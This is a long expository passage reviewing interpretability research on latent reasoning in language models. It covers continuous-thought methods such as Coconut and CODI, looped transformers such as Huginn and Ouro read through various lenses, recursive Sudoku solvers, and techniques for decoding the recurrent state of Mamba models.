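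A second experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o wrote passages related to the correct answers without stating them, and the researchers placed each passage before its question. A model trained with these passages answered nearly all test questions correctly when the passage concerned the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost none when the passage concerned a wrong answer. A model trained without them answered slightly more than 60% correctly in all three cases.

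Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the continuous thoughts. Errors that followed the planted cue rose from 20% after the first pass through the data, when the model still wrote out all its reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced continuous thoughts. But they didn't train a model that kept written reasoning for both passes, and a second pass through the biased data could have the same effect without continuous thoughts. The experiments do show that Coconut training doesn't protect a model against misleading cues. ProsQA also has a built-in regularity, since new edges tend to start from deeper nodes, and nobody has measured how well a fine-tuned model could do by using that alone.

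### Networks that learn only the puzzles

Networks trained from scratch behave differently. *The Illusion of Superposition?* reports on transformers with 2 to 12 layers trained on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. Given i thoughts, the network had to predict the i-th node on the route, so it never trained on a full written solution. In the two-layer version, the lens gave the most probability to the correct next node but a substantial share to its wrong neighbors, and the distribution moved along the route from thought to thought. The same pattern appeared when the network first learned to write out its solutions and then switched to thoughts, so training on written solutions first doesn't by itself prevent a thought from holding several candidates.

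Removing the thoughts did great damage. The main results come from one run per depth, and an appendix adds averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Layers | Main run, with thoughts | Main run, without | Three runs, with thoughts | Three runs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 13.8% | 96.0 ± 0.9% | 30.9 ± 8.4% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 16.0% | 96.9 ± 1.2% | 33.2 ± 25.0% |
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.0% | 83.4 ± 2.5% | 67.9 ± 5.5% |
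| 12 | 91.2% | 34.1% | 71.7 ± 8.8% | 54.4 ± 23.4% |

The paper's conclusion that depth doesn't lead networks to bypass their thoughts fits the main runs better than the averages over three runs. On average, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by 65 points with two layers but only 15 to 17 points with eight or twelve. In the deeper networks, the target also appeared early in the lens readings, without intermediate steps, much as in the fine-tuned GPT-2. One possible explanation is that extra layers let a network follow more edges while it reads the question. Poor training could also explain these results, since the deep networks were less accurate even with their thoughts intact, and Zhu and colleagues needed different training settings to get high accuracy from 12 layers.

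Width had a clearer effect. The researchers kept the total size near 15 million parameters and made the network deeper and narrower:

| Layers | Numbers per vector | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

When only the width of a two-layer network varied, accuracy with thoughts rose from 67.1% at 128 numbers per vector to 75.4% at 256, 91.6% at 384 and 96.7% at 768. Adding layers to very narrow networks helped little. With 64 numbers per vector, the best accuracy at any depth was 68.3%, and the thoughts contributed at most about three percentage points.

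This agrees with the idea that a thought needs room for many nodes at once, but the numbers don't match the theory closely. With 40 tokens, Zhu and colleagues' construction needs about 120 numbers per vector, but trained networks of width 128 were far from solving the task. The required width also depends on how the network is trained, since Zhu and colleagues got a much lower accuracy from a two-layer network of width 384. The narrow networks may be limited more by how easily training finds a good arrangement of the nodes than by the space available for them.

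### Why accuracy falls below a coin toss

Without its thoughts, the two-layer network was right 13.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two candidates. If it had to choose one of the candidates, such a low score would mean that it had information about the answer but usually chose the other candidate, because reversing its choices would give the right answer 86.2% of the time.

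More likely, it named something else. *The Illusion of Superposition?* doesn't say how it scored the networks trained from scratch. Among the narrowest, which had eight numbers per vector, a two-layer network with all its thoughts scored 40.8% and an eight-layer one 24.6%. Networks that had learned nothing would score about 50% in a forced choice between two answers, so the scoring probably counted any other token as wrong.

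Training also pushes the network toward naming another token. The network learned to name the node that matches the number of thoughts so far, and the final answer always came after several thoughts. Without thoughts, it may name an early node or behave arbitrarily, because this case never occurred in training. The spread between runs suggests that the behavior is partly arbitrary, since one four-layer network scored 61.8% without thoughts while the average over three runs was 33.2%.

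The drop from 94.5% to 13.8% therefore combines the loss of whatever the thoughts stored with the loss of the signal that it is time to answer. Only the first loss is relevant to whether a search took place. The fine-tuned models took an easier test, because they only had to rank two candidates and could hardly fall much below 50%. Scoring both kinds of network in the same way would make them comparable. Replacing the thoughts with those from a different puzzle of the same length would be better still, because it would keep the signal to answer.

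Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, shows how much the choice of ablation can matter. The model was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, which Kshirsagar trained to explain a chess position in five written sections and then choose a move. Four continuous thoughts later replaced the first two sections. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded strong legal moves, as judged by a chess engine, and penalized illegal moves and false claims of checkmate. Kshirsagar ran the same six conditions before and after this last stage, on 100 positions, and counted legal moves:

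| What happened to the four thoughts | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 48% | 58% |
| Replaced by one average thought, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Replaced by random vectors of similar length | 48% | 60% |
| Removed | 44% | 57% |
| Removed, with padding tokens in their place | 39% | 53% |
| Replaced by zeros | 1% | 9% |

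The rows other than zeros show that the model hardly needs its thoughts, and that whatever they contain about the particular board makes no measurable difference to legality. The collapse under zeros probably happened because the model never received such an input in training, so that test alone would wrongly suggest that the model can't play without its thoughts. In a repeat with 1,000 positions after reinforcement learning, removing the thoughts did reduce performance by a small but statistically significant amount, while replacing them with random or average vectors still had no detectable effect.

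Kshirsagar concludes that latent training mainly changes the model's weights, and that the thoughts don't serve as a scratchpad during play. The evidence is reasonable for this model, but we can learn little about search from it. The model wrote three sections of explanation after its thoughts, so it could have done any necessary reasoning there. It matched the engine's preferred move only 9 to 10% of the time, about as often as a random legal move would, so it may not have been searching at all. Counting legal moves also can't show whether different thoughts lead to different legal moves.

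### Mixing words in a model without extra training

A more direct way to get several candidates into one vector is to put them there. Soft Thinking is a method that needs no training. At each reasoning step, an ordinary model computes probabilities for the next token, and Soft Thinking feeds back a weighted average of the embeddings of the likeliest tokens in place of a single one:

ẽ = Σ p(k) · e(k), summed over the likeliest tokens k,

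where e(k) is the embedding of token k and p(k) its probability. If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "8" a probability of 0.1, the next input is nine parts "7" and one part "8".

*The Illusion of Superposition?* tested whether the network treats such a mixture differently from a plain token. At every 50th step, the researchers ran the model once with the mixture and once with the most likely token alone, then compared the hidden states. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, averaged 0.996 in the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B. Lens readings in the middle layers were also almost identical.

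Much of this follows from the method, because the mixtures were on average close to a single token. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread and is zero when one token has all the weight. The average for QwQ-32B was 0.18 nats, which for two tokens corresponds to a split of roughly 95 to 5. The more even mixtures mostly combined prepositions, punctuation or formatting marks. An average of two kinds of bracket reflects uncertainty about how to write a formula, not different plans for solving the problem.

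So the researchers also gave 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight. The hidden states in the middle layers still ended up close to those for the single most likely token. Equal weights on three tokens did have some effect, reducing QwQ-32B's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 97.1% to 94.0% and making its reasoning about a quarter longer. With the usual probability weights, accuracy was never higher than with ordinary decoding and at most one percentage point lower.

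They attribute this to training on next-token prediction, which they say teaches a network to commit to one token. They fed equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from throughout its training, and measured the entropy of the lens readings at each layer. Entropy collapsed in the last layers of the finished model, however many tokens were in the mixture, but stayed near the maximum in a copy with random weights. The collapse developed gradually across the snapshots, and it was still present in a GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut.

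The experiment only partly supports the explanation. The last layers have to predict the next word, and they can do so confidently even when the input mixes several alternatives. For example, a network given a mixture of "cat" and "dog" might confidently predict "is" while its middle layers still represent both animals. The collapse is more serious for Coconut because the last layer's vector becomes the next thought. Alternatives could then survive only in parts of that vector that the lens doesn't show, or in the stored states of earlier layers, which later positions can still attend to.

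### Whether one set of thoughts can yield several solutions

If a thought can hold more than one line of reasoning, training on several correct solutions per problem should give it more to store. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Suleymanzade and colleagues tested this in controlled experiments earlier that year and found that neither Coconut nor CODI benefited from the additional solutions. This is weak evidence against superposition because, according to Zhu and colleagues, a network learns to spread its weight across several routes even when training shows it only one route per puzzle.

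Kim and colleagues measured something closer to the original promise, the chance that at least one of many attempts at a problem is correct. In Coconut and CODI, the thoughts for a given question are always the same, and only the sampled words of the answer vary between attempts. If the thoughts held several solutions in a usable form, repeated sampling should bring out answers from each of them. These are the results for GPT-2, with MATH500 as a set of much harder problems than the network had trained on:

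| Method | GSM8k, 1 attempt | GSM8k, 512 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 47.5% | 89.5% | 2.8% | 43.5% |
| Soft Thinking | 48.4% | 48.5% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| Coconut | 32.5% | 59.7% | 0.8% | 13.2% |
| CODI | 37.9% | 76.3% | 2.5% | 30.7% |
| New thoughts for each attempt | 40.5% | 78.6% | 1.5% | 43.4% |

Soft Thinking gives almost the same answer every time, which fits the finding that its mixtures behave like single tokens. Coconut and CODI produce different answers from fixed thoughts, but they find fewer correct ones than written reasoning does. Even a correct answer may be a lucky guess, because 512 attempts at a small whole number will include some. The last row shows Kim and colleagues' own method, which trains a network to draw a new set of thoughts for each attempt from a distribution learned from several written solutions.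 This method is only slightly ahead of CODI on GSM8k, but it matches written reasoning on the hard problems. For those problems, alternatives were apparently easier to get from different sets of thoughts than from a single set that had to contain them all.

None of these experiments covers every way of training a language model to reason in vectors. *The Illusion of Superposition?* cites a competing claim by Deng and colleagues (2025) that their training method, Latent-SFT, enables superposition in language models. Their paper's title, *Latent Reasoning in LLMs as a Vocabulary-Space Superposition*, suggests that the candidates are words in the model's own vocabulary, where a lens could find them. Latent-SFT could therefore be tested in the same way, by comparing the answers with and without the thoughts and following the candidates from one thought to the next. The ProsQA tests on fine-tuned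 models covered only Coconut and CODI, so they don't settle whether models use parallel paths when they are trained with Latent-SFT, when their thoughts are trained by reinforcement learning, or when they refine their hidden states in a loop.

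## Models that loop over the same layers

Huginn, the looped model from Geiping and colleagues, runs its output block only once per token, after the last loop. In each loop, its four looped layers receive only the encoded input and the vector they produced in the previous loop (5,280 numbers per position), so the state isn't converted into words between loops.

Huginn's training does not tie particular loops to particular reasoning steps. Geiping and colleagues trained it only to predict the next token, on about 800 billion tokens of web text, scientific writing, code and mathematics. They used 32 loops on average and backpropagated through only the last eight. CODI, by contrast, learns to write out solutions with the same network that produces its continuous thoughts. Huginn's training data also contain mathematical reasoning, but its loss does not reward it for holding one partial result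 after ten loops and the next after twenty.

Looping improves Huginn's answers. On GSM8k, it solves none of the problems with one loop and 34.8% of them with 32. It writes out its reasoning in that test, though, so the loops only have to improve each written token.

### Arithmetic read through two lenses

To see what the loops can do alone, the researchers in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* told Huginn to return only the final answer. They ran it for 16 loops on questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, of which it solved 19%, and read the state after every layer. One lens was the ordinary logit lens. The other, the coda lens, first passes the state through Huginn's output block, also called the coda. The two gave nearly opposite results:

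| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 of the loop | many numbers | almost no numbers, often words like "answer" |
| Layer 3 | many numbers | numbers mixed with words |
| Layer 4 | almost no numbers | almost only numbers |

In one case, the logit lens decoded a fourth-layer vector as "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same vector as "6", "5" and "1". The output block normally receives vectors only from the fourth layer, which probably explains why it can decode those vectors but not ones from the other layers.

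The researchers then looked for signs of step-by-step calculation in 67 questions that Huginn got right and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, such a calculation should bring up the 6 first and the 7 some loops later. They used the layer that suited each lens, the third for the logit lens and the fourth for the coda lens. Both digits rose in the ranking within the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. For most questions, the order reversed around the sixth loop. This could mean that Huginn revises its answer using the intermediate result, but the researchers did not test this.

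The baseline was the word "the", which is never the answer to a sum. Another digit would have been a stricter baseline, because a model about to output a digit may rank all digits highly, and 6 could have risen in rank for that reason alone. The accuracy figures are also little evidence of hidden steps. Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1% of GSM8k with four loops and 4.9% with 32, a gain of about 24 problems, and 256 loops did no better. With written reasoning and 64 loops, it solved 24.9% under the same strict scoring.

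BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, an informal 30-hour project, independently developed the same coda lens. When Huginn computed 732 + 359 = 1091, the lens's top prediction for the third digit changed from 0 to 9 between loops 22 and 23. A forgotten carry would have given 8, so the 0 doesn't look like a partial sum, and the loop seems to have replaced a wrong guess with the right digit. The project covers only a few examples and includes no interventions.

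### What the loops settle on

Many looped models approach a fixed point, which is a state that another loop leaves unchanged. For example, a loop might halve its state and add the input. With an input of 3 and a starting state of 0, the state goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and approaches 6. From a starting state of 20, it goes to 13, 9.5 and 7.75, and also approaches 6. Someone who reads the 6 can work out the input, but not the starting state or the steps in between. A settled state in a real model may still contain partial results, but not necessarily the order in which the model computed them.

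Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, measured how far each layer's state was from its state after 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama all settled quickly. Each layer settled at a different point, so the state goes through the same cycle on every loop. This would explain why the two lenses disagree so regularly on Huginn. Its four layers arrange their vectors differently however long the loop runs, so a lens that works on one layer can fail on the next.

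Unlike the other models, Ouro drifted without settling. According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026), most looped language models follow either Ouro's design or Huginn's. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers, starts from the word embeddings and doesn't receive the input again. When Blayney and colleagues tested networks with random weights, feeding the input back in on every loop usually made the state settle, but it didn't when the networks used Ouro's way of rescaling vectors.

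*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) confirms that the states and attention patterns of Huginn and Parcae change less and less with each loop. Different positions need different numbers of loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that in Huginn this number is only weakly related to where the position falls in the text (a rank correlation of 0.14). Geiping and colleagues also saw some tokens' states circle around a point or drift in one direction, for example on a number in a maths problem, but Blayney and colleagues found such cases rare.

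The predicted word can keep changing even as the hidden state changes less with each loop. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, tracked the top-ranked word after each loop in eight models. In six of them, 76% to 89% of the words in an answer were final after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% were final by then, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. The base versions of Ouro, which were trained with four loops, predicted the next word of a prompt best at the third or fourth loop and got worse with further loops.

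These averages cover whole answers, in which most words are easy to predict from the ones before. A few difficult words could be revised many times without changing the average much. That may be why harder maths problems barely changed the number of revisions per word, while Huginn's revisions on plain arithmetic rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

### A lens fitted to the loop

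Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a lens that takes its correction from the model itself. They measured how a small change in an early state h changes a later state, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(later)/∂h(early), p = softmax(U·J·h).

In the earlier toy example, where later layers swap the first two coordinates, J is that swap. The state (1, 2, 5) becomes (2, 1, 5), and the lens correctly gives "seven". The average is useful only if the later layers treat a change in roughly the same way on every text. If they keep the change's sign on half of the texts and flip it on the other half, J is zero and the lens shows nothing, whatever the state contains.

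A lens fitted to the final state of Ouro, a looped model, showed only punctuation in the first three loops. Wang and Reid therefore fitted a separate lens for the end of each loop, which made the content readable. They gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the lens showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second it showed "Italy", an intermediate answer that the prompt never names, and "Italy" remained in later loops. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable from the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth.

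In Huginn, each lens could read only the one or two loops before its own target. With lenses spread along the loop, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third loop onwards for a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi. Tokyo is the answer, so reading it doesn't reveal an intermediate step. "French", which is closer to an intermediate step, appeared by the third loop when the prompt asked for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower. On the boot riddle, "Italy" appeared late and weakly. In a chat version of the riddle it hardly appeared, and Huginn wrongly answered with the euro.

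Wang and Reid also tested whether Huginn's state stores the content read with the lens. From a given loop onwards, they replaced the encoded input with the encoding of a prompt that differed in one word. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the change came at loop 12 of 16, and the old answer faded from the readings within about two loops. The halving loop likewise moves from 6 towards 8 if its input changes from 3 to 4. Huginn recomputes its content from the input on each loop, and its state retains little from before the last two loops, although these trials used only three pairs of prompts.

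Ouro also rebuilds its content on each loop, so edits had an effect only if they continued through all the remaining loops. These editing results go beyond the evidence in Ouro's original paper, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which treated the latent process as something researchers could not manipulate and only recorded how predictions changed from loop to loop.

### Puzzle solvers that revise a whole grid

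Small recursive networks for puzzles are easier to read. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, takes a grid such as an unfinished Sudoku and outputs the completed one. It keeps a slow high-level state and a fast low-level state, and updates them for up to 16 rounds. Training compares the output after every round with the correct solution, so the model's own output layer gives a full grid at each round. The Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (2025), stores its current answer explicitly in a separate state. A single network updates a latent state several times and then uses it to revise the answer.

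Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on very hard Sudokus. The model solves 55.0% of them. On a typical puzzle, the error stayed level for many rounds and then dropped to zero almost at once. In some failures, the state settled at a false fixed point, a wrong grid that further rounds did not change. The model could also fail on a Sudoku with one empty cell, and on very easy puzzles it kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time. Ren and Liu conclude that it guesses. They raised accuracy to 96.9% by adding easier puzzles to the training set and combining many varied attempts.

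Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that the solution improves steadily on average with each round, and Ren and Liu also saw a smooth decline in their averages. Individual puzzles can still be solved suddenly. For example, if three puzzles with 30 wrong cells each are solved all at once after rounds 3, 8 and 13, their average error falls from 30 to 20, then 10, then 0.

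Ren and Liu's results look more like successive guesses than a search frontier. They interpret the false fixed points as grids that break few rules but can't be improved by small changes. A local search, which improves one candidate at a time, gets stuck in the same way. Local search also benefits from fresh starts, so the gain from many attempts doesn't show that the model only guesses. The Tiny Recursive Model seems to get stuck too, since *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites work in which random noise freed it from states that depended on its starting point.

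Rodrigues and Kang's interventions show that the states affect the output. When they copied the high-level state from one Sudoku into another, the output moved towards the first puzzle's clues and overwrote some of the second puzzle's given digits. Linear probes could tell with about 90% accuracy whether a grid broke the rules, but deleting the directions the probes used did no more damage than deleting random ones. In mazes, probes found the path in both states, but their accuracy didn't show which state the model relied on. Swapping the low-level state between mazes destroyed 43% to 56% of valid paths from the fourth round on, while swapping the high-level state had little effect until the last round.

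### The missing teacher and the mismatched lens

A plain logit lens finds partial results at predictable positions in CODI's continuous thoughts, but not in Huginn's loops. One possible reason is that Huginn never had a teacher that writes out reasoning. When Liang and Pan removed both the alignment term and the training on written solutions from CODI, the last bridge state became hard to read. Ouro has a training target for every loop, although the target is the next word and not a step of reasoning. At the end of each Ouro loop, the logit lens assigns a probability of 0.61 to 0.65 to the word the model eventually outputs, compared with 0.02 to 0.045 inside Huginn's loop. Training intermediate states on a target makes them more word-like. But the "Italy" in Ouro's middle layers had no such target, so a bridge state can be readable without a teacher that spells it out.

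The evidence for a mismatched lens is stronger, because changing only the lens changed the decoded text from unrelated words to digits in Huginn and from punctuation to "Italy" in Ouro. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reports that Ouro's earlier states can go straight to the output matrix, while Huginn's must pass through the output block first. But the output block, like the tuned lens, serves to predict the next word, so it may remove a 6 that Huginn isn't about to output.

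Neither explanation takes into account how little Huginn can calculate without writing out its steps. It solves under 5% of GSM8k problems that way, while the CODI models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied solve 42% to 56%, so Huginn's loops may contain few partial results to find. This would fit its failure on the boot riddle, where the country hardly appeared in the readings. Applying Wang and Reid's lenses to the 67 arithmetic questions, with other digits as the baseline, would show whether the partial results were there. Testing the teacher's role would require training the same looped network with and without a loss on written solutions.

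## How a state-space layer stores and returns information

A looped model can return to its input on every pass, but a state-space layer processes each token only once, so any information it uses from earlier tokens has to come from its recurrent state. Decoding that state therefore starts with the rules the layer uses to write, keep and read information.

### Keeping, writing and reading

In the simplest case the state is a single number, h. At each token the layer updates it and produces an output y:

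h(t) = A(t)·h(t−1) + B(t)·x(t), y(t) = C(t)·h(t).

A(t) is the share of the old state that the layer keeps, B(t) is the strength with which it writes the new input x(t), and C(t) scales what it reads out. Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every token. Mamba computes them from the current input, and Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, set out the rules as follows:

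Δ(t) = softplus(S_Δ·x(t)), A(t) = exp(a·Δ(t)), B(t) = Δ(t)·S_B·x(t), C(t) = S_C·x(t).

The three S matrices and the negative number a are fixed after training. Softplus is always positive, so A(t) lies between 0 and 1.

The gate Δ(t) sets both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how strongly it writes the input. With a = −1, a gate of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and writes the input at a hundredth of its strength, while a gate of 3 keeps 5% and writes the input at three times its strength. *Mamba-3* (2026) describes the same trade-off in Mamba-2.

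If a token leaves a 1 in the state and A stays at 0.9, then 0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003 of it remains after 100 more tokens. With A at 0.999, about 0.90 remains after 100 tokens, but only 0.00005 after 10,000. The fraction that survives depends on the sum of the gates since the layer wrote the item, so a single token with a gate of 3 cuts it to 5% even if every other gate is close to zero. To hold an item, the layer needs a low gate at every later token, and it computes each of those gates from that token's own input.

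A real layer holds many such numbers. Mamba-1 has a separate gate for each channel, and Mamba-2 has one for each head, which is a group of channels. A layer can therefore keep an item in one channel or head while it overwrites another.

In Nvidia's Mamba-2 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, each layer's state has 1,048,576 numbers, while a hidden state has 4,096. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) lists the model's published configuration as 56 layers, each with 128 heads of 64 channels, and 128 state numbers per channel. That makes 128 × 64 × 128 numbers per layer and 58,720,256 in the whole model, or about 117 megabytes at 16 bits each. This count leaves out the last few inputs that each layer keeps for a short convolution. A transformer of the same width and depth that stored a full key vector and a full value vector for every token would need as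 much memory after 128 tokens.

### From a recurrence to an attention map

Applying the recurrence repeatedly, starting from an empty state, gives

y(1) = C(1)·B(1)·x(1),
y(2) = C(2)·A(2)·B(1)·x(1) + C(2)·B(2)·x(2),

and in general a weighted sum over the tokens so far, in which token j has the weight

α(t, j) = C(t)·A(t)·A(t−1)···A(j+1)·B(j).

If three tokens have gates of 1, 0.01 and 0.69, with a = −1, C = 1 and the factor S_B·x equal to 1, their weights in the third output are 1 × 0.99 × 0.50 ≈ 0.50, 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005 and 0.69. The second token's weight is so small that the layer has almost skipped it.

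Ali and colleagues arrange these weights in a grid with a row for each output and a column for each input, making a map like those drawn from a transformer's attention. Unlike a transformer's attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 in each row, Mamba's can be negative and have no fixed sum. Mamba's weight between two tokens also depends on the gates of all the tokens between them. Because every channel has its own map, a Mamba layer has about a thousand times as many maps as a transformer layer. To get one map for a whole model, Ali and colleagues average over the channels, add a term for the part of the vector that bypasses each layer, and multiply the layers' maps together.

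Ali and colleagues tested the maps mainly on image classifiers. They blacked out parts of an image, starting with those the map ranked highest, and measured how accuracy fell. A lower area under the accuracy curve means the map found the parts that mattered, and with the plain maps it was 17.3 for Mamba and 20.7 for a transformer. When they started with the lowest-ranked parts, where a higher figure is better, Mamba scored 34.0 and the transformer 40.8. Mamba lost more accuracy in both tests, so it may just be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, as they acknowledge. The scores suggest that the maps carry some information about which inputs matter, but they can't establish which model is easier to explain.

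### LaTIM's token-by-token decomposition

The weights α describe the recurrence exactly, but the recurrence is only one part of a Mamba layer. Before it, a convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it, and a nonlinear function called SiLU transforms the result. Column j in one of Ali and colleagues' maps therefore corresponds to a blend of token j and the few tokens before it. After the recurrence, the layer multiplies the output by a second gate and projects it back to the width of the hidden state.

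In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) write a whole layer's output at position i as a sum of vectors, one from each token up to i. The convolution, the recurrence and the projection are all linear, so they act on each token's contribution separately. Their method, LaTIM, treats the second gate and a normalization step in Mamba-2 as fixed multipliers. The SiLU function prevents an exact split, because SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. For contributions of 1 and 2, SiLU(3) = 2.86, while SiLU(1) + SiLU(2) = 2.49. For contributions of 2 and −2, the true value is 0, while the separate values add up to 1.52. LaTIM applies SiLU to each contribution separately anyway, because this gave a smaller error than the alternatives Pitorro and Treviso tried.

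The score for each pair of tokens then comes from the length of its vector, or from how much closer that vector brings the sum to the full output. In one variant, the score is how well the vector matches the output word.

Pitorro and Treviso tested the maps on tasks where they knew which tokens should matter. In the copying task, small models repeated a string of 50 tokens, so the map should show a diagonal line. In the translation task, they compared the maps with word alignments between German or French sentences and their English translations. The ranges below cover two model sizes and three sets of sentences:

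| Model and method | Copying: average precision (higher is better) | Translation: alignment error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, Ali and colleagues' maps | 0.36 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Mamba-1, MambaLRP | 0.22 | 0.47–0.68 |
| Mamba-1, LaTIM (vector length) | 0.41 | 0.44–0.49 |
| Mamba-2, Ali and colleagues' maps | 0.49 | 0.69–0.85 |
| Mamba-2, LaTIM (vector length) | 0.86 | 0.35–0.52 |

MambaLRP is an earlier method that traces relevance backward from the output through the network. The translation comparison favors the other two methods because their figures come from the best layer, while MambaLRP combines all layers. When LaTIM also combined all layers, its error on Mamba-1 was 0.67 to 0.71, higher than MambaLRP's. The alignments also show which words a good translation should match, but a model may translate a word correctly while relying on other words.

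The approximation seems to do little harm. Removing SiLU makes the decomposition exact. Pitorro and Treviso removed it from a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model and continued training. The model's alignment error was 0.46, the same as for a model that kept SiLU through the same extra training, and its translation quality hardly changed.

LaTIM also helps diagnose mistakes. A Mamba-2 model had to return the number paired with one of several keys in a long text. When it gave a wrong number, LaTIM's map showed that the model had not focused consistently on the right key.

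### What a map leaves out

These maps show which inputs influenced an output and how strongly, but not what the state contains. In the upper layers, the input vector at each position already contains information from earlier tokens. If the map gives a high weight to the position after "3 + 4", the layer may have stored the 3 and the 4 there, or the 7, or only the fact that a sum has ended.

The weights also include C(t), so a map covers only what the layer reads at step t. If a prompt contains two phone numbers and asks for one of them, the other can remain intact in the state and still get almost no weight. Without C(t), the product A(t)···A(j+1)·B(j) measures how much of each token remains in the state, whether or not the layer reads it, but it doesn't show what information about the token remains.

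In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) used the Jacobian lens to read Mamba's recurrent state directly. They found intermediate concepts there, often more reliably than in the layer's output.

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct text from the state in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*. They ran a passage through a pretrained Mamba, copied its final state into a second Mamba, and trained the second one to write out the passage. For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. Tokens at the start of a passage were missing up to six times as often as those at the end. Numbers were missing more often than any other part of speech. In 256-token passages of news text, the smallest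 model's reconstructions omitted 50.8% of the numbers, and those of a model with 1.4 billion parameters omitted 22.7%.

These figures can be too high or too low. The second Mamba is a language model, so it can guess common words that the state no longer contains. It could also miss a number that is still there in a form it hasn't learned to read.

### A table compressed into the state

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how a Mamba layer can store a list of facts and how to get it back. In their task, the model reads pairs of a letter (the key) and a number (the value), such as A 6, B 3, C 7, and has to answer 3 when it later sees B.

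A simplified version of the layer keeps only the linear parts and sets the transition parameter A to 1, so that nothing in the state decays. To store the fact "A 6", where A is the key and 6 is the value, this layer first replaces each token with a code of D numbers. A convolution that spans two tokens then places each token's code beside the previous token's code, so the layer has the codes for both A and 6 when it reaches the 6. A projection compresses the key's code to N numbers. The layer multiplies every number in the value's code by every number in the compressed key's code and adds the resulting D × N grid to the state, which all the facts share.

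To answer a query, the layer compresses it as it does the keys, then multiplies the state by the compressed query. This returns every stored value, weighted by the similarity between its key and the query. The output matrix then converts the result to scores for the words in the vocabulary.

A tiny version fits into four numbers. Let the codes have two numbers each, with (1, 0) for both A and 6, (0, 1) for both B and 3, and (0.6, 0.8) for both C and 7. The three facts add these grids to the state:

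| Fact | Grid (rows separated by a semicolon) |
|---|---|
| A 6 | 1, 0; 0, 0 |
| B 3 | 0, 0; 0, 1 |
| C 7 | 0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64 |
| State after all three | 1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 1.64 |

The three facts overlap in the state, because C 7 adds to all four numbers, including the two that hold A 6 and B 3. To decompress it, one multiplies the state by each value's code on one side and each key's code on the other, which gives a score for every possible pair:

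| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | **1.36** | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.48 | **1.64** | 1.60 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 1.60 | **2.00** |

The highest score in each column is the right answer, so four numbers were enough to store a table of nine cells. The margin for B is only 0.04 because its code is similar to C's, and storing another fact could easily reverse it. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, which stores each item at a location computed from a shortened form of its key.

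A trained layer may do the same thing with different codes, because the model can rotate all its codes and undo the rotation in a later matrix without changing any output. Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied together all the matrices on the path from a token into the state, and did the same for the path from the state to the output. In a linear Mamba layer they trained on the task, the combined matrices compared the current token with the key of each stored pair and returned that pair's value, as in the designed version, and almost everything else was close to zero. Without the convolution, a layer of this kind failed the task completely.

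In a heatmap, the raw state of the trained layer looks random, but projecting it with the same combined matrices gives a table that closely resembles the true table of keys and values. The method needs no labels or extra training, since it uses only the model's own weights. Unlike an attention map, it recovers every fact in the state, including those that have not been queried.

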